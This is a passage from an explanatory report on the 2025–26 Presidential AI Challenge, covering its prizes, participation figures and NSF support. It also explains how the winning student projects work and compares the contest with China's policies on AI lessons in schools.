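| Middle school, Track I: Northstar Middle School, Washington | 3 | $30,000 |
| Middle school, Track II: Julia Landon College Preparatory School, Florida | 1 | $10,000 |
| High school, Track I: Upper Darby Senior High School, Pennsylvania | 1 | $10,000 |
| High school, Track II: North Allegheny High School, Pennsylvania | 1 | $10,000 |
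| Educators, Track III(a): Star Elementary School, North Carolina | 1 | $10,000 |
| Educators, Track III(b): Camden Catholic High School, New Jersey | 3 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **19** | **$120,000** |

The total is half of what the government would have owed if every winning team had been full. Three of the four champions in middle and high school worked alone, although the contest allowed teams of four. The table shows what the rules promised, not confirmed payments, because the prizes depended on available funding and the White House did not mention the money in its account of the ceremony.

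The first lady spoke first, saying "Today is about opening doors" and encouraging the winners to keep using AI "as a muse". She expected the technology to make social programs more efficient, education more personal and the economy larger, and to bring a "democratization of intellect" that would change even people's openness to other cultures. She gave no warning like the one in January, though a sentence about keeping one's own judgment would have fitted easily into a speech to young people who build AI tools, even at an awards ceremony.

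She asked the students to "safeguard America's leading position in the world of technology". The president's order of April 2025 had also referred to keeping a lead. She did not mention China in the remarks published by the White House, although some of the press presented the day as part of a race with it.

Kratsios spoke next, and New India Abroad's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* reports his speech at length. He called AI "a magical technology" that "can and needs to be demystified". He was particularly pleased that the contest had attracted students who don't focus on science and mathematics. But he described the contest's purpose much as he had at the launch, as bringing young Americans together "in using AI tools to improve the lives of their communities".

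He then listed some of the problems the students had taken on, from slow local government to hazardous chemicals, and concluded that "they all succeeded". This is harmless as congratulation, but it can't be a finding, because Track I teams only had to write proposals, which can't be tested until someone builds them.

### How many students took part?

The standard figures for the contest's size come from the ceremony. Melania Trump said that more than 20,000 students had participated, from all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and 49 military schools in 10 countries. Kratsios said that the competitors had produced more than 2,500 projects. That is about eight students per project, which is puzzling because middle and high school teams could have at most four members.

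Elementary classes could explain the difference, since the rules set no limit on the size of an elementary group. Whether they do depends on how many whole classes entered. Suppose that middle and high school teams averaged three students, and that all 2,500 projects came from students. The share of projects that must have come from elementary schools to reach 20,000 students is then:

| Average size of an elementary group | Elementary share needed |
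|---|---|
| 22 (a whole class) | 26% |
| 15 | 42% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 5 | Impossible |

The first row is quite plausible. It would require about 660 classes, and nearly three quarters of all participants would have been in elementary school. The last row is impossible because even 2,500 groups of five would include only 12,500 students. Any teachers' projects among the 2,500 would raise the required shares, unless the organizers also counted the students in those teachers' classes.

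The elementary groups whose size is public were small. The national champion teams had four and five members, and two pupils at Lakeridge, on Mercer Island, won Washington State's title for a built elementary project. But these groups were all winners, and a few keen children with a patient adult can probably make a more polished project than a class of 22, so their size is weak evidence of how large the other groups were.

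The other explanation is that the 20,000 includes students who registered but never finished. Every team had to register before it could submit, so the organizers would have had both counts. If projects averaged three students each, about 7,500 students submitted something and 12,500 dropped out. That would not be surprising in a voluntary contest that ran for five months with the winter holidays near the end. The official wording fits either explanation. The White House wrote that the contest had "engaged" more than 20,000 students, and the first lady said they had "participated", which could loosely describe a student who registered, attended one online session and gave up.

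The White House gave no breakdown by age or stage, but the 20,000 figure seems most likely to include some hundreds of whole classes and many unfinished projects. Every student who submitted a project that met the rules received a certificate, according to the Miami Herald's *Melania Trump hosts AI Challenge Awards for educators, students*, so the number of student certificates, if the organizers released it, would show how many students finished. Without that number, it is safest to treat 20,000 as a count of those who took some part.

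Even at face value, the figure means that only about one in 2,700 of the country's roughly 54 million K-12 students took part. Most American schools cannot have had a participant, although entries came from every state and the first lady said the contest had been "broadly welcomed across our nation".

The AI contest compares better with other contests. The Congressional App Challenge, in which members of the House of Representatives have run coding competitions in their districts since 2015, drew more than 12,000 students and almost 4,000 apps in 2024. Middle and high school students can enter in teams of up to four, which is consistent with about three students per app. The AI contest attracted more students in its first year than the older contest in its tenth, but about a third fewer projects. Which comparison is fairer depends on what the 20,000 figure represents. Either way, this was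 a respectable start for a new competition, but far too small by itself to make much difference to AI literacy across the country.

### How the National Science Foundation supported teams

Some teams had federal help. Trump's order had told agencies to rely on existing funding, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) did this by adding money to grants it had already made. NSF's *Supplemental Funding Requests to Support K-12 Artificial Intelligence Teams* invited researchers with active grants from its education directorate to apply for up to $25,000 each. These "team catalysts" were to find students or teachers, form them into teams and mentor them. The money could pay for equipment, software, travel, stipends and local events.

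A teacher could not apply directly, so a school's chance of help depended on whether a funded researcher took an interest in it. NSF tried to correct for this by requiring each applicant to plan for places with a particular need for AI education. Some researchers supported teams outside their own states. The University of North Dakota supported winning teams in Montana and Wyoming, and Tufts University, in Massachusetts, supported two in Missouri.

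NSF made 40 of these awards for close to $1 million, so the average was near the maximum. The total was about eight times the cash due to all the national champions combined, and teams received it while they were still working on their projects. For students who lack equipment or a knowledgeable adult, funding teams during their projects is probably a better use of public money than a larger prize.

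NSF lists 17 supported projects, from 12 universities and colleges, that reached the state level of the competition. One of them, Carrie Robledo's insect lesson, which North Carolina State University sponsored, won its region and then a national title. NSF presented her win as a demonstration of what mentoring and hands-on learning can do. One winner can't show that, because nobody knows how Robledo would have done without the support.

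NSF had expected to support about 100 teams. If it did, 17 percent of them became state champions, compared with up to 19 percent across the contest, which had up to 472 state titles for some 2,500 projects. One in 17 of the supported state champions went on to win a regional title, while the rules provided for about one in 12. There is no sign that supported teams won more often than others, although the numbers are small and NSF has not published how many teams it actually helped. If the researchers deliberately chose beginners in places with little AI teaching, an average result might even be a good one.

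The support also came late. Researchers had until 7 November 2025 to apply, and the contest closed on 20 January. Pei-Ling Hsu and two colleagues at the University of Texas at El Paso received $24,999, one dollar under the limit, to mentor teams and hold practice competitions online, according to the university's *Empowering K-12 Artificial Intelligence Teams Through Collaborative Project-Based Learning* (2026). Their funding began on 1 December, seven weeks before the deadline, including the winter break. It runs until the end of August 2027, however, so much of the money may help teams in the second round.

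## The winning projects and how they work

Of the eight national champions, three won with proposals, three with tools that students had built, and two with teaching projects. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Melania Trump honors Indian American students for White House AI challenge* that they came from 40 finalists. There were also 40 regional titles, so the White House seems to have invited every regional champion.

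| Project | Entrant | Purpose | What the team made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Insect Detectives | Star Elementary School, North Carolina | Second graders train a model to identify insects | A lesson |
| Urban blight detection | Julia Landon College Preparatory School, Florida | Finds neglected property in street-view images | A tool |
| Hotel room identification | Upper Darby Senior High School, Pennsylvania | Matches evidence photographs to hotels | A proposal, with a demonstration |
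| IRIS | North Allegheny High School, Pennsylvania | Helps visually impaired people get around cities | A tool |
| Homework Helper | Alcoa Intermediate School, Tennessee | Guides children through their homework | A proposal |
| Friendzone | Community group in Aldie, Virginia | Advises children about bullying | A chatbot |
| SkillUp | Northstar Middle School, Washington | Helps people repair things | A proposal |
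| AI-Augmented Molecular Design | Camden Catholic High School, New Jersey | Biology students predict protein structures | A teaching module |

Public information about the projects is uneven. ORISE lists the champions but doesn't describe what they made. The contest asked builders how accurate their outputs were, so the judges presumably saw some test results. But designs and test results are hard to find for the blight tool, IRIS, Friendzone and SkillUp. The best guide to how those four work is the standard method for each task, though the students may have done something different.

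### Insects: how Teachable Machine learns from a few photographs

The projects on insects, blight, hotel rooms and navigation all need a computer to recognize something in a picture. The insect lesson is the easiest to follow, and its method is a common starting point for the other three.

Carrie Robledo's second graders trained their classifier with Teachable Machine, a free Google website that requires no coding. A class makes a category for each insect, adds photographs from files or a webcam, and presses a button. About a minute later, the website can label whatever the pupils hold up to the camera.

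Training an image classifier from scratch usually takes many thousands of photographs, and a class of seven-year-olds might collect a hundred. The website can work with so few because it reuses a network that Google has already trained, a technique called *transfer learning*.

A *neural network* is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic. The first layer takes in the color values of the photograph's pixels, and each layer passes its results to the next. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones to more complicated patterns such as stripes, fur or wheels. The last layer turns those patterns into a score for each category.

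Teachable Machine starts with MobileNet, a small network that Google trained on more than a million labeled photographs of animals, vehicles, household objects and so on. It drops MobileNet's last layer, which chose among 1,000 categories, and leaves the other layers exactly as they were. The pupils' photographs then train a small replacement for the missing part, roughly like this:

1. The unchanged layers turn each photograph into a list of more than a thousand numbers, which record how strongly various patterns appear in it.
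2. The new final part multiplies these numbers by adjustable *weights* and combines them into one score for each insect.
3. A formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the insects. Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 for ant, beetle and butterfly become 66, 24 and 10 percent.
4. Training adjusts these weights, and no others, to bring the percentages closer to the pupils' own labels. By default it goes through the whole set of photographs 50 times.

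The network responded to wing-like patterns before the children started, so they don't teach it to detect wings. They use their photographs only to teach it which patterns go with the word "butterfly".

The percentages can be misleading because they have to add up to 100 across the categories the class has made. If the only categories are ant, beetle and butterfly, the model will label a spider as one of those three, possibly with "95%" beside the name.

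In this example with invented numbers, a class wants to train a model to tell ants, beetles and butterflies apart. It starts with 30 training photographs of ants, all on pavement, 30 of beetles, all on leaves, and only ten of butterflies. It tests the model on 60 new photographs, 20 of each insect, with half of the ants and beetles on pavement and half on leaves. The last two columns show what might happen if the class added 65 training photographs in one of two ways.

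| | First model | More photographs, same backgrounds | More photographs, mixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants, training photographs | 30 on pavement | 45 on pavement | 30 on pavement, 15 on leaves |
| Beetles, training photographs | 30 on leaves | 45 on leaves | 30 on leaves, 15 on pavement |
| Butterflies, training photographs | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Ants wrong, out of 20 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Beetles wrong, out of 20 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
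| Butterflies wrong, out of 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Correct, out of 60** | **39 (65%)** | **43 (72%)** | **52 (87%)** |

Most of the first model's errors on ants and beetles are ants on leaves and beetles on pavement, because its weights depend on the background. More photographs of the same kind help only the butterflies, which were short of examples. The mixed photographs also help the ants and beetles, since the background no longer indicates which insect is in the picture. The class couldn't have worked this out from the score of 39 without looking at which pictures the model got wrong.

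The test photographs also have to be new. Teachable Machine can set aside some of a class's photographs for testing, but if the pupils took them in a quick burst with a webcam, the test photographs will be nearly identical to the training ones, and the model will seem more accurate than it is. *Teaching Google's Teachable Machine to Elementary School Students* (yurigushiken, 2025) describes a fourth-grade lesson in which pupils trained a model to recognize the work of painters such as Picasso and Van Gogh and set aside some paintings for the test.

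The main risk of the insect project is that a child who saw only correct labels could conclude that the computer knows what a beetle is. The labeling mistakes themselves harm nobody. Robledo addressed the risk directly. According to NSF, her pupils "analyzed errors and improved training data", which helps children see that the computer doesn't know what a beetle is. NSF reported no error counts and no measure of what the children understood afterward. Robledo may have some evidence of learning, since the contest invited teachers in her track to submit it, for example from a pilot run.

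### Urban blight: the same method with harder labels

The winning middle school project from Jacksonville, Florida, uses street-view images to help cities find blight, which is neglected or abandoned property such as boarded-up houses and overgrown vacant lots. City officials often learn about blight from complaints and inspections, which are slow and patchy. The project is meant to help them find it faster and to support "proactive, data-driven public safety improvements", as Langreo and Prothero put it.

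A student could build such a tool much as the second graders built theirs, with "blighted" and "not blighted" in place of ants and beetles. Labeling is the hard part, because somebody has to decide which buildings count as blighted.

In *Experiment 1 (Detroit housing)*, Jay used demolition as a stand-in for distress. The distressed group was 1,600 homes that the city of Detroit had demolished within a year of a street-view photograph, and the comparison group was 1,600 ordinary homes with assessed values between $6,300 and $25,000. Jay held back 200 homes from each group for testing and trained the model on the rest. The model classified 87 percent of the 400 test homes correctly.

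That is a good result for an experiment, but a city inspector would see a much higher share of false alarms, because half of Jay's test homes were distressed and in most places the share is far lower. Suppose a district has 10,000 homes, of which 200 are distressed, and the model is 87 percent accurate on both distressed and sound homes. It would find 174 of the 200 distressed homes, but it would also flag 1,274 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only about one flagged home in eight would be distressed. The tool would still be useful for deciding which homes to inspect first, since it would narrow 10,000 visits to 1,448, but it would not be accurate enough for deciding whom to fine.

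Professional systems usually give more than a yes-or-no answer. The technology company Development Seed (2024) used more than 180,000 street-view images to classify several signs of blight, such as broken windows and vacant lots, and to predict how severe each case was. Unlike an insect classifier, whose percentages add up to 100 because an ant can't also be a beetle, a model of this kind needs a separate score for each sign, since a building can have broken windows and also stand beside a vacant lot.

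Researchers have also used street-view images to track whole neighborhoods over time. In *Using computer vision to measure spatial-temporal change of building conditions*, Fitzgerald, Deng and Wang trained a network on images taken in five US cities over 13 years. They then applied it to Boston from 2007 to 2017 and found that changes in upkeep matched economic trends, including the Great Recession, which is some evidence that the model's scores reflect real conditions. Tracking neighborhoods is easier than judging one house, because random errors tend to cancel out over many buildings.

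Bias doesn't cancel out, and it is the main risk for a blight detector. Jay's labels record which houses Detroit chose to demolish, and a city may demolish more in some neighborhoods than others for reasons unrelated to the houses' condition. Development Seed pointed out that blight data usually reflect where people have reported it, which may not be where the needs are most urgent. A model trained on complaints could therefore learn where people complain rather than where blight is worst. Even with perfect records, peeling paint might be due to a negligent landlord or an elderly owner who can't afford a painter.

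How much harm this does depends on how the city uses the list. Data Science for Social Good's *Early warning of blight and structural deterioration risk for neighborhood revitalization* describes a Baton Rouge project that planned to connect the properties it identified with resources for repair. A false alarm there might waste an inspector's afternoon. If the city used the same list to issue fines or send police patrols, the mistakes would harm residents. The Jacksonville project's stated purpose includes public safety, which could mean either repair or enforcement.

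Neither the White House nor Education Week mentioned any check for bias, though the student may have made one. A simple check would compare error rates in rich and poor neighborhoods, using labels from people who had visited the buildings.

### Hotel rooms: searching for a match

Traffickers often photograph victims in hotel rooms, and identifying the hotel gives investigators a place to start looking. The winning high school proposal, from Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, would automatically collect images of 64,000 hotels from the internet and compare them with photographs from the dark web (websites reached through anonymizing software). It would look for details such as carpet designs and headboards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Upper Darby student was honored at the White House* (2026).

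The student also made a framework and a demonstration, which is more than Track I required, and suggested how police across the country could use the tool. The newspaper reported no test results. According to the newspaper, the student described the prize as $22,500, more than double the $10,000 in cash that the rules promised. The larger figure may include cloud credits and other prizes.

The idea is established. Researchers at George Washington University, Temple University and the software company Adobe had already assembled Hotels-50K, a collection of more than a million images from over 50,000 hotels, and trained a network to recognize them. Investigators at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children use the researchers' basic method, according to NVIDIA's *Using AI To Stop Child Trafficking*. The student's database would cover somewhat more hotels, but it isn't clear whether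 the proposal would identify hotels any better.

A classifier with a separate category for each of 64,000 hotels would be awkward, because many categories would have only a few photographs and every new hotel would need a new category. The usual alternative is to search for similar photographs. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, as in the insect lesson, but here the developers train it to produce similar lists for photographs from the same hotel.

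One common training method uses three photographs at a time: a starting photograph, another from the same hotel, and one from a different hotel. The program measures the distance between the lists of numbers and calculates

error = max(0, distance to same hotel − distance to different hotel + margin).

The developers choose a fixed margin. The error is zero only when the photograph of a different hotel is farther away than the photograph of the same hotel by at least that margin. Otherwise the program adjusts the network's weights to bring the two matching photographs closer together and push the third away. After training, the program converts every hotel photograph into numbers once and stores the results. For a new photograph, it calculates the distance to each stored one and shows the investigator the closest.

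For example, a search might return three hotels at distances of 0.21, 0.23 and 0.60 (invented numbers). The second is almost as close as the first and might belong to the same chain, with the same carpet, so a good tool would show both. It should also be able to report no match, because a plain search always returns a closest hotel, even when the right one isn't in the database.

The task is hard partly because evidence photographs are often poor and taken from odd angles, according to the researchers behind TraffickCam, an app through which travelers contribute pictures of their hotel rooms. A room can also look quite different from others in the same hotel and almost the same as one in another hotel. The student's plan may add another difficulty, because many hotel pictures on the internet are advertisements, with good lighting and a tidy bed, and don't look much like the evidence. Travelers'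 snapshots are probably closer, and more than 150,000 people have contributed to TraffickCam.

A wrong match is the main danger. Police might search the wrong hotel while the victim remains in another, or suspect a guest or employee who has nothing to do with the crime. The size of the database increases this risk. If a tool wrongly accepted one hotel in 1,000, a search of 64,000 would produce about 64 false matches. An investigator should treat a match as a lead and look for independent evidence, such as a booking record or the view from the window.

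The newspaper's account doesn't mention an error rate or a rule that a person must check each match. According to the district's superintendent, the student had previously explained his school's weapons detection system to other students and spoken to school superintendents about "the good and the bad" of AI. He may well have covered human checks in the proposal, but his earlier experience isn't evidence that he did.

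### IRIS: recognizing hazards in time

The winning high school tool is meant to guide visually impaired people through complicated city surroundings. Its full title, published by the White House, calls it a "Low-Cost Spatiotemporal AI Framework". *Spatiotemporal* means it uses information about both space and time. A single photograph can show a car ahead, but a pedestrian also needs to know how far away the car is and whether it's getting closer.

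A standard system of this kind does the following:

1. A camera takes several pictures a second.
2. An *object detector* marks each person, car or obstacle in the picture with a box and a label.
3. A distance sensor, or a second model, estimates how far away each object is.
4. The program links the boxes from one picture to the next, so that it can follow a particular car.
5. It warns the user by sound, speech or vibration.

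The fourth step is where time comes in, and it allows a neat calculation. If a car approaches the camera at a steady speed, its image grows. Let its width be w₁ pixels in one picture and w₂ in another taken t seconds later. The time left before it reaches the camera is

t × w₁ ÷ (w₂ − w₁).

If the car's image grows from 50 to 55 pixels in half a second, the answer is 0.5 × 50 ÷ 5, or five seconds. The program can calculate this without the car's size, speed or distance, but its boxes must be accurate. An error of one pixel in the second width would change the answer to 4.2 or 6.3 seconds.

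Keeping the cost low makes all of this harder because cheap computers are slow. Yang (2025), in *Efficient assistive technology with computer vision*, adapted an existing vision model to recognize a single object and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer. The model was 96 percent accurate and took about 0.62 seconds per detection. That delay is tolerable for detecting a trash can, since a person walking at 1.3 meters per second covers only 0.8 meters in that time, but a car at 30 miles an hour covers more than eight meters.

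Developers can *quantize* a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it uses less memory and runs faster. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) runs a quantized model on an even smaller Raspberry Pi, and combines the camera with a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light. The sensor can detect a nearby object even if the model fails to recognize it. The device works without an internet connection, which also helps with privacy. The paper describes it as a supplement that "does not replace traditional mobility aids" or professional training.

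Blind pedestrians also have to find their way around a city. A phone's satellite location can easily be off by the width of a street, so it may place them on the wrong side of the road. *InSight* (2026), a navigation assistant for phones, corrects the user's position and direction by comparing the camera's view with OpenStreetMap, a free online map. It works continuously, unlike apps that require the user to stop, point the camera and ask for a description. The public accounts do not show whether IRIS also helps users find their way or concentrates on obstacles.

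The most serious failure would be a missed hazard. If the device is usually reliable, its user will come to treat silence as a sign that the way is clear. Too many false warnings are also dangerous, because people learn to ignore them. A cane gives partial protection, but because it sweeps the ground, it can miss a low branch or an open truck door. Duke University's *Data+: AI-Powered Hazard Detection for the Visually Impaired* (2026) notes that head injuries from such obstacles remain common, so a camera could help by detecting what the cane misses.

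Another student project, *AI-Powered Vision for Enhanced Spatial Navigation of the Visually Impaired*, tested its device by counting users' collisions on a test course. In a real setting, people using the device had an average of 0.66 collisions per course, compared with 4.5 with a cane and 8.8 with no aid. Counting collisions is a good measure, but the size of the difference depends heavily on who took part. A sighted volunteer in a blindfold will be much clumsier with a cane than a blind person who has used one for 20 years.

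Comparable results for IRIS are hard to find, as is any account of whether blind people tried it or what it does when the camera fails. It was a built solution, and its student answered judges' questions twice, so there was presumably something to demonstrate. But a short showcase at the White House couldn't have established whether it is safe to use at a busy intersection.

### Homework, bullying and repairs: when a chatbot gives advice

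Homework Helper, Friendzone and SkillUp all give advice. Developers usually build such apps by writing instructions for a large language model that a company has already trained. Unlike the insect lesson, this doesn't change the model's weights. The instructions become part of the text the model responds to, so they influence its answers but don't guarantee them.

The fourth and fifth graders behind Homework Helper tried out their idea in Google's Gemini by describing what they wanted a "Gem", a customized version of the chatbot, to do. Tennessee Firefly's *Alcoa Intermediate School AI Club Wins $10,000 National Award* reports that the children asked around in Alcoa and found that many pupils struggled with math homework and had no parent who could help. They designed an app that would ask guiding questions, and were adamant that it shouldn't just give the answer. A child stuck on 7 × 8,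 for example, might get the question "What is 7 × 7, and how much more do you need?"

They later extended the idea to all subjects and added a planner, which would compare a child's homework with the week's other activities and send a reminder in time to finish. They meant the planner to set the app apart from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. It's a sensible feature, though an ordinary calendar program could do most of it without AI.

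The club had about 35 members, but only four could travel to Washington. The official list of champions names only those four, so a winning team's listed size can be far smaller than the number of children who worked on the project. Their teacher spent the first week on what AI is and isn't. One of the pupils, a ten-year-old, told the judges that they hadn't used AI "a whole lot" and had done much of the thinking themselves.

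The students addressed one obvious risk, that the app would do the child's homework, but they seem to have paid less attention to the risk of wrong hints. The app is for children whose parents can't help with the mathematics, so the families who need it most are the least likely to notice a mistake. The app is still a concept, and nobody has reported a test of its hints. As of June 2026, the University of Tennessee had applied for a grant to develop it and was waiting for a decision.

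A bad answer from Friendzone could do more harm. It is meant to give students "a safe space to describe situations, understand their feelings, and receive advice", according to Langreo and Prothero. A child who reports that a classmate has been rude may need only sympathy and a suggestion. But if she reports that an older boy has threatened to hurt her after school, she needs an adult, and the chatbot should tell her to find one rather than offer a breathing exercise.

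Children don't always describe danger plainly. The University of Washington Information School's *MSIM team designs guardrails for mental-health chatbot* (2026) describes He@lio, a chatbot for teenagers. In a sample reply to a teenager upset by an argument with parents, He@lio suggests slow breaths or a short walk. That's good advice after an ordinary argument, but not if the teenager is calling a beating an "argument". He@lio's designers consulted mental health professionals, which should help with such cases but can't eliminate them.

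A common safeguard is to check each message before the chatbot replies. If the message suggests violence, abuse or self-harm, the program sends a fixed response written by an expert and directs the child to a trusted adult or a crisis line. To test this, a team could ask school counselors to write 100 messages, half of which call for an adult. The team would then count how many of those 50 the program misses, because failing to refer a child who needs an adult is a much worse mistake than referring one who doesn't.

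It isn't publicly known whether the Friendzone team, five elementary pupils, did anything like this, or what happens to the messages children type into the app. These are heavy demands to make of children that age, but the adults who helped could reasonably be expected to meet them, especially if other children are going to use the app.

Accounts of SkillUp conflict. Langreo and Prothero describe an app that helps people "fix, repair, and mend things" instead of buying new ones, while Ramesh describes a platform for personalized learning. The first description is more specific and comes from reporters who summarized all eight projects, so it's probably the better guide. (An app that teaches people to repair things could also fit both.)

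Such an app would typically take a description or photograph of the broken item, look for a matching repair guide, and have a language model turn the guide into steps. Its worst failure would be giving an instruction that injures someone. A microwave oven, for example, can hold a dangerous electric charge after being unplugged. A careful design would refuse to help with some repairs and show the original guide beside the chatbot's version. SkillUp was a proposal, and public accounts of it don't mention safety limits.

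### Protein structures in AP Biology

The teachers at Camden Catholic High School wrote a module for AP Biology, a college-level course that many American high schools offer. Students play scientists at a research startup and use AlphaFold, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to study proteins.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, trained on many thousands of shapes that scientists had already measured, predicts it from the order of the amino acids. The students then simulate *docking*, in which a program tries a small molecule, such as a possible drug, in many positions against the protein and estimates how well it fits.

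AlphaFold produces a detailed picture even where its prediction is poor, so a student could easily mistake a guess for a fact. The model also gives each part of the protein a confidence score from 0 to 100, which students can learn to read. Docking adds more uncertainty, because a molecule that fits well in a simulation may not stick to the real protein, let alone work as a medicine.

The teachers designed the module so that students must survey the scientific literature and understand the biology before they use the software, and it deliberately uses areas where a person must check the AI's accuracy, according to Camden Catholic High School's *AI presidential challenge winners* (2026). "AI-durable" in the title presumably means that a student can't do the assignment well by handing it to a chatbot. All the tools are free and run in a browser, so a school needs only basic laptops.

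The school gives no results from the students' work and doesn't describe how they check a docking score. One way to check is to use controls, as in the University of Texas at Austin's *Testing AI Predictions of Protein Structure and Binding (Biochemistry)*, a class exercise for college and advanced high school students. The class docks one molecule known to bind to the protein and another known not to. If the program scores both about equally well, its score for a new molecule is poor evidence of whether that molecule binds.

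## AI lessons in Chinese schools and the claim that America is catching up

On 10 June 2026, the day after the White House ceremony, the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat presented the contest as an American attempt to catch up with China. Shpitz's Hebrew article, *Melania's "Little Einsteins"* (2026), called the American effort a "direct response" to competition from China, where it said AI is an official part of the primary and secondary curriculum. Shpitz wrote that in large cities such as Beijing, AI lessons are compulsory and children learn image recognition and machine learning and do practical projects from a young age. Shpitz added that China had already built AI deeply into its education system, and that America could lose its edge by starting late.

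Shpitz cited no documents or figures for China. Much of the account is right or nearly right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence:

- The United States created the contest in response to China.
- AI is an official subject in Chinese schools.
- It is compulsory in Beijing and other large cities.
- China has already embedded AI deeply in its education system.
- American schools are behind, and the contest helps them catch up.

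Most of the public evidence on AI lessons in China is about what schools are required to teach. Some schools may not give those lessons, and pupils may learn little from them, so it is much easier to check what is compulsory than which country is ahead.

### China's national policy, 2024 to 2026

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* is a notice to provincial education departments dated 18 November 2024, five months before Trump's order. It was the first national document on the topic, according to China Policy's *AI education in elementary and secondary schools by 2030*, although Beijing and Shanghai already had their own guidance.

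The ministry wanted schools to teach AI within existing courses rather than as a new subject. These courses included information technology, science, labor education and a course of hands-on projects called "comprehensive practical activities". The youngest children were to experience AI, older primary and junior high pupils to understand and apply it, and senior high students to create projects with it. The notice sets no minimum number of lessons. Its goal is to "basically universalize" AI education by 2030, wording that allows for some schools not managing it.

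Much of the notice is encouragement to local authorities to add AI to their own curricula and, if they have the means, to recruit specialist teachers. The ministry also required local governments to train teachers, spend more on AI education and regularly assess what schools were doing. Trump's order has a similar mixture of firm and soft wording. The main difference is that Chinese provinces are expected to carry out national education policy, while American states can ignore a president's ideas about what to teach.

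In May 2025 the ministry published two guidelines, which the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025) summarizes. One sets out what pupils should learn:

- **Primary pupils** try out speech and image recognition, handle simple data and use visual programming, in which children assemble a program from blocks on a screen.
- **Junior high students** learn the basics of machine learning and how data and algorithms interact. They also build simple *agents*, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence.
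- **Senior high students** build simple models, combine AI with other subjects, and study its effects on society and national security.

A child who followed this whole sequence would learn a good deal *about* AI in a sensible order. The contest's guidebook has no comparable sequence. It covers what teams submit and leaves the teaching to their supervisors. The other Chinese guideline covers the use of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. It lets teachers use AI to help with assignments and grading but discourages them from having it evaluate students directly.

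The *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Education wrote with four other government bodies, followed in April 2026. It called for schools to offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality". Localities, with guidance, were to write curriculum guidelines and set the number of lessons at each stage of schooling, so China still had no single national requirement for hours. The plan also provided for AI literacy standards for teachers and added AI to the examination for teaching qualifications, which should matter more in the long run than another set of aims for pupils. Rural schools were to get help using national online platforms to offer the courses.

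Only one of the plan's numbered items is about AI lessons for schoolchildren. Many of the others are about *using* AI in education, including for tutoring, grading, exam supervision, scientific research and campus security.

On 29 June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its education plan for 2026 to 2030. It calls for AI education at every stage of schooling and better AI literacy among students, according to National Business Daily's *State Council: Advance AI Education at Every Stage of Schooling* (2026). This gave the policy the backing of the whole government, but AI lessons are a small part of the plan. Xinhuanet's *State Council Issues the 15th Five-Year Plan for Education* (2026) reports 23 main tasks and 15 major projects, and its summary of the 2030 goals doesn't mention AI lessons. The specific 2030 target for schools comes from the ministry's documents.

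### How many lessons pupils must have

The firmest requirements are local. In *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026), Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning of Reuters reported that nearly half of the country's provinces and municipalities had binding plans for AI in education by November 2026. That is an unusual degree of coordination, although most still had no binding plan. Chen and Ning spent weeks visiting schools, interviewing more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and reviewing over 100 academic papers and procurement records, along with the provinces' plans.

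The requirements vary widely by place. The figures for Beijing and Guangdong province come from the Australian summary, and those for Guangzhou, Guangdong's capital, come from the Guangzhou Education Bureau's *Measures on AI in Primary and Secondary Education (2025–2027)*. The right-hand column gives the minimum total over nine years of compulsory schooling, assuming 35 teaching weeks a year.

| Place | Minimum | Total, grades 1–9 |
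|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 8 class hours a year | 72 |
| Guangdong | 6 hours a year in grades 1–4, 10 in grades 5–9 | 74 |
| Guangzhou | 3 class hours a semester in grades 1–2, 1 every two weeks in grades 3–8 | About 117 |
| Shanghai | 30 hours a year in every grade | 270 |

Beijing's rule took effect in September 2025. A class hour in China is usually 40 to 45 minutes, so pupils in Beijing are entitled to about six hours of AI teaching a year. Chinese primary pupils have roughly 1,000 lessons a year, so Beijing's minimum is less than 1 percent of their lessons and Shanghai's is about 3 percent. Six hours is enough for the insect lesson from North Carolina and a discussion of why the model made mistakes, but not for a course in machine learning. Over nine years, though, pupils in Beijing would get about 54 hours.

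Schools in Beijing can teach AI in separate classes or within other subjects, and schools in Guangzhou use time from information technology, science and similar courses. This means that schools do not have to find extra room in a full timetable, but it also makes the requirement hard to enforce. A school could meet part of it by relabeling existing lessons, and an official counting hours from a timetable might not notice.

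Some places moved quite quickly from encouraging AI lessons to requiring them. In September 2024, the overall aim of the Shanghai Municipal Education Commission's *Action Plan for AI in Basic Education (2024–2026)* was to "encourage and support" schools in trying out AI lessons, and two years later Reuters found the 30-hour rule. According to Li's *Not Only Competing with America on Chips* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, lists Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou as places that began requiring AI education in the 2025–26 school year.

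Two poorer regions in the northwest, Ningxia and Gansu, plan to include AI literacy in high-stakes school entrance exams by 2027. Zeng (2026) reported in *Gansu Promotes AI Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* that Gansu will teach AI through existing subjects and develop 30 centers for AI education. An exam would probably make schools take AI more seriously than a minimum number of hours would. It could also encourage teachers to drill pupils in definitions, because it is easier to test in writing whether pupils can define "training data" than whether they can find out why a classifier failed.

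### The November 2026 framework

When Reuters published its investigation on 16 November, China had no standard way to measure AI literacy. Selena Guo of China Policy told the reporters that widely adopted ways of assessing it were "still being built". The ministry's next step, which may have been a response, is dated 17 November.

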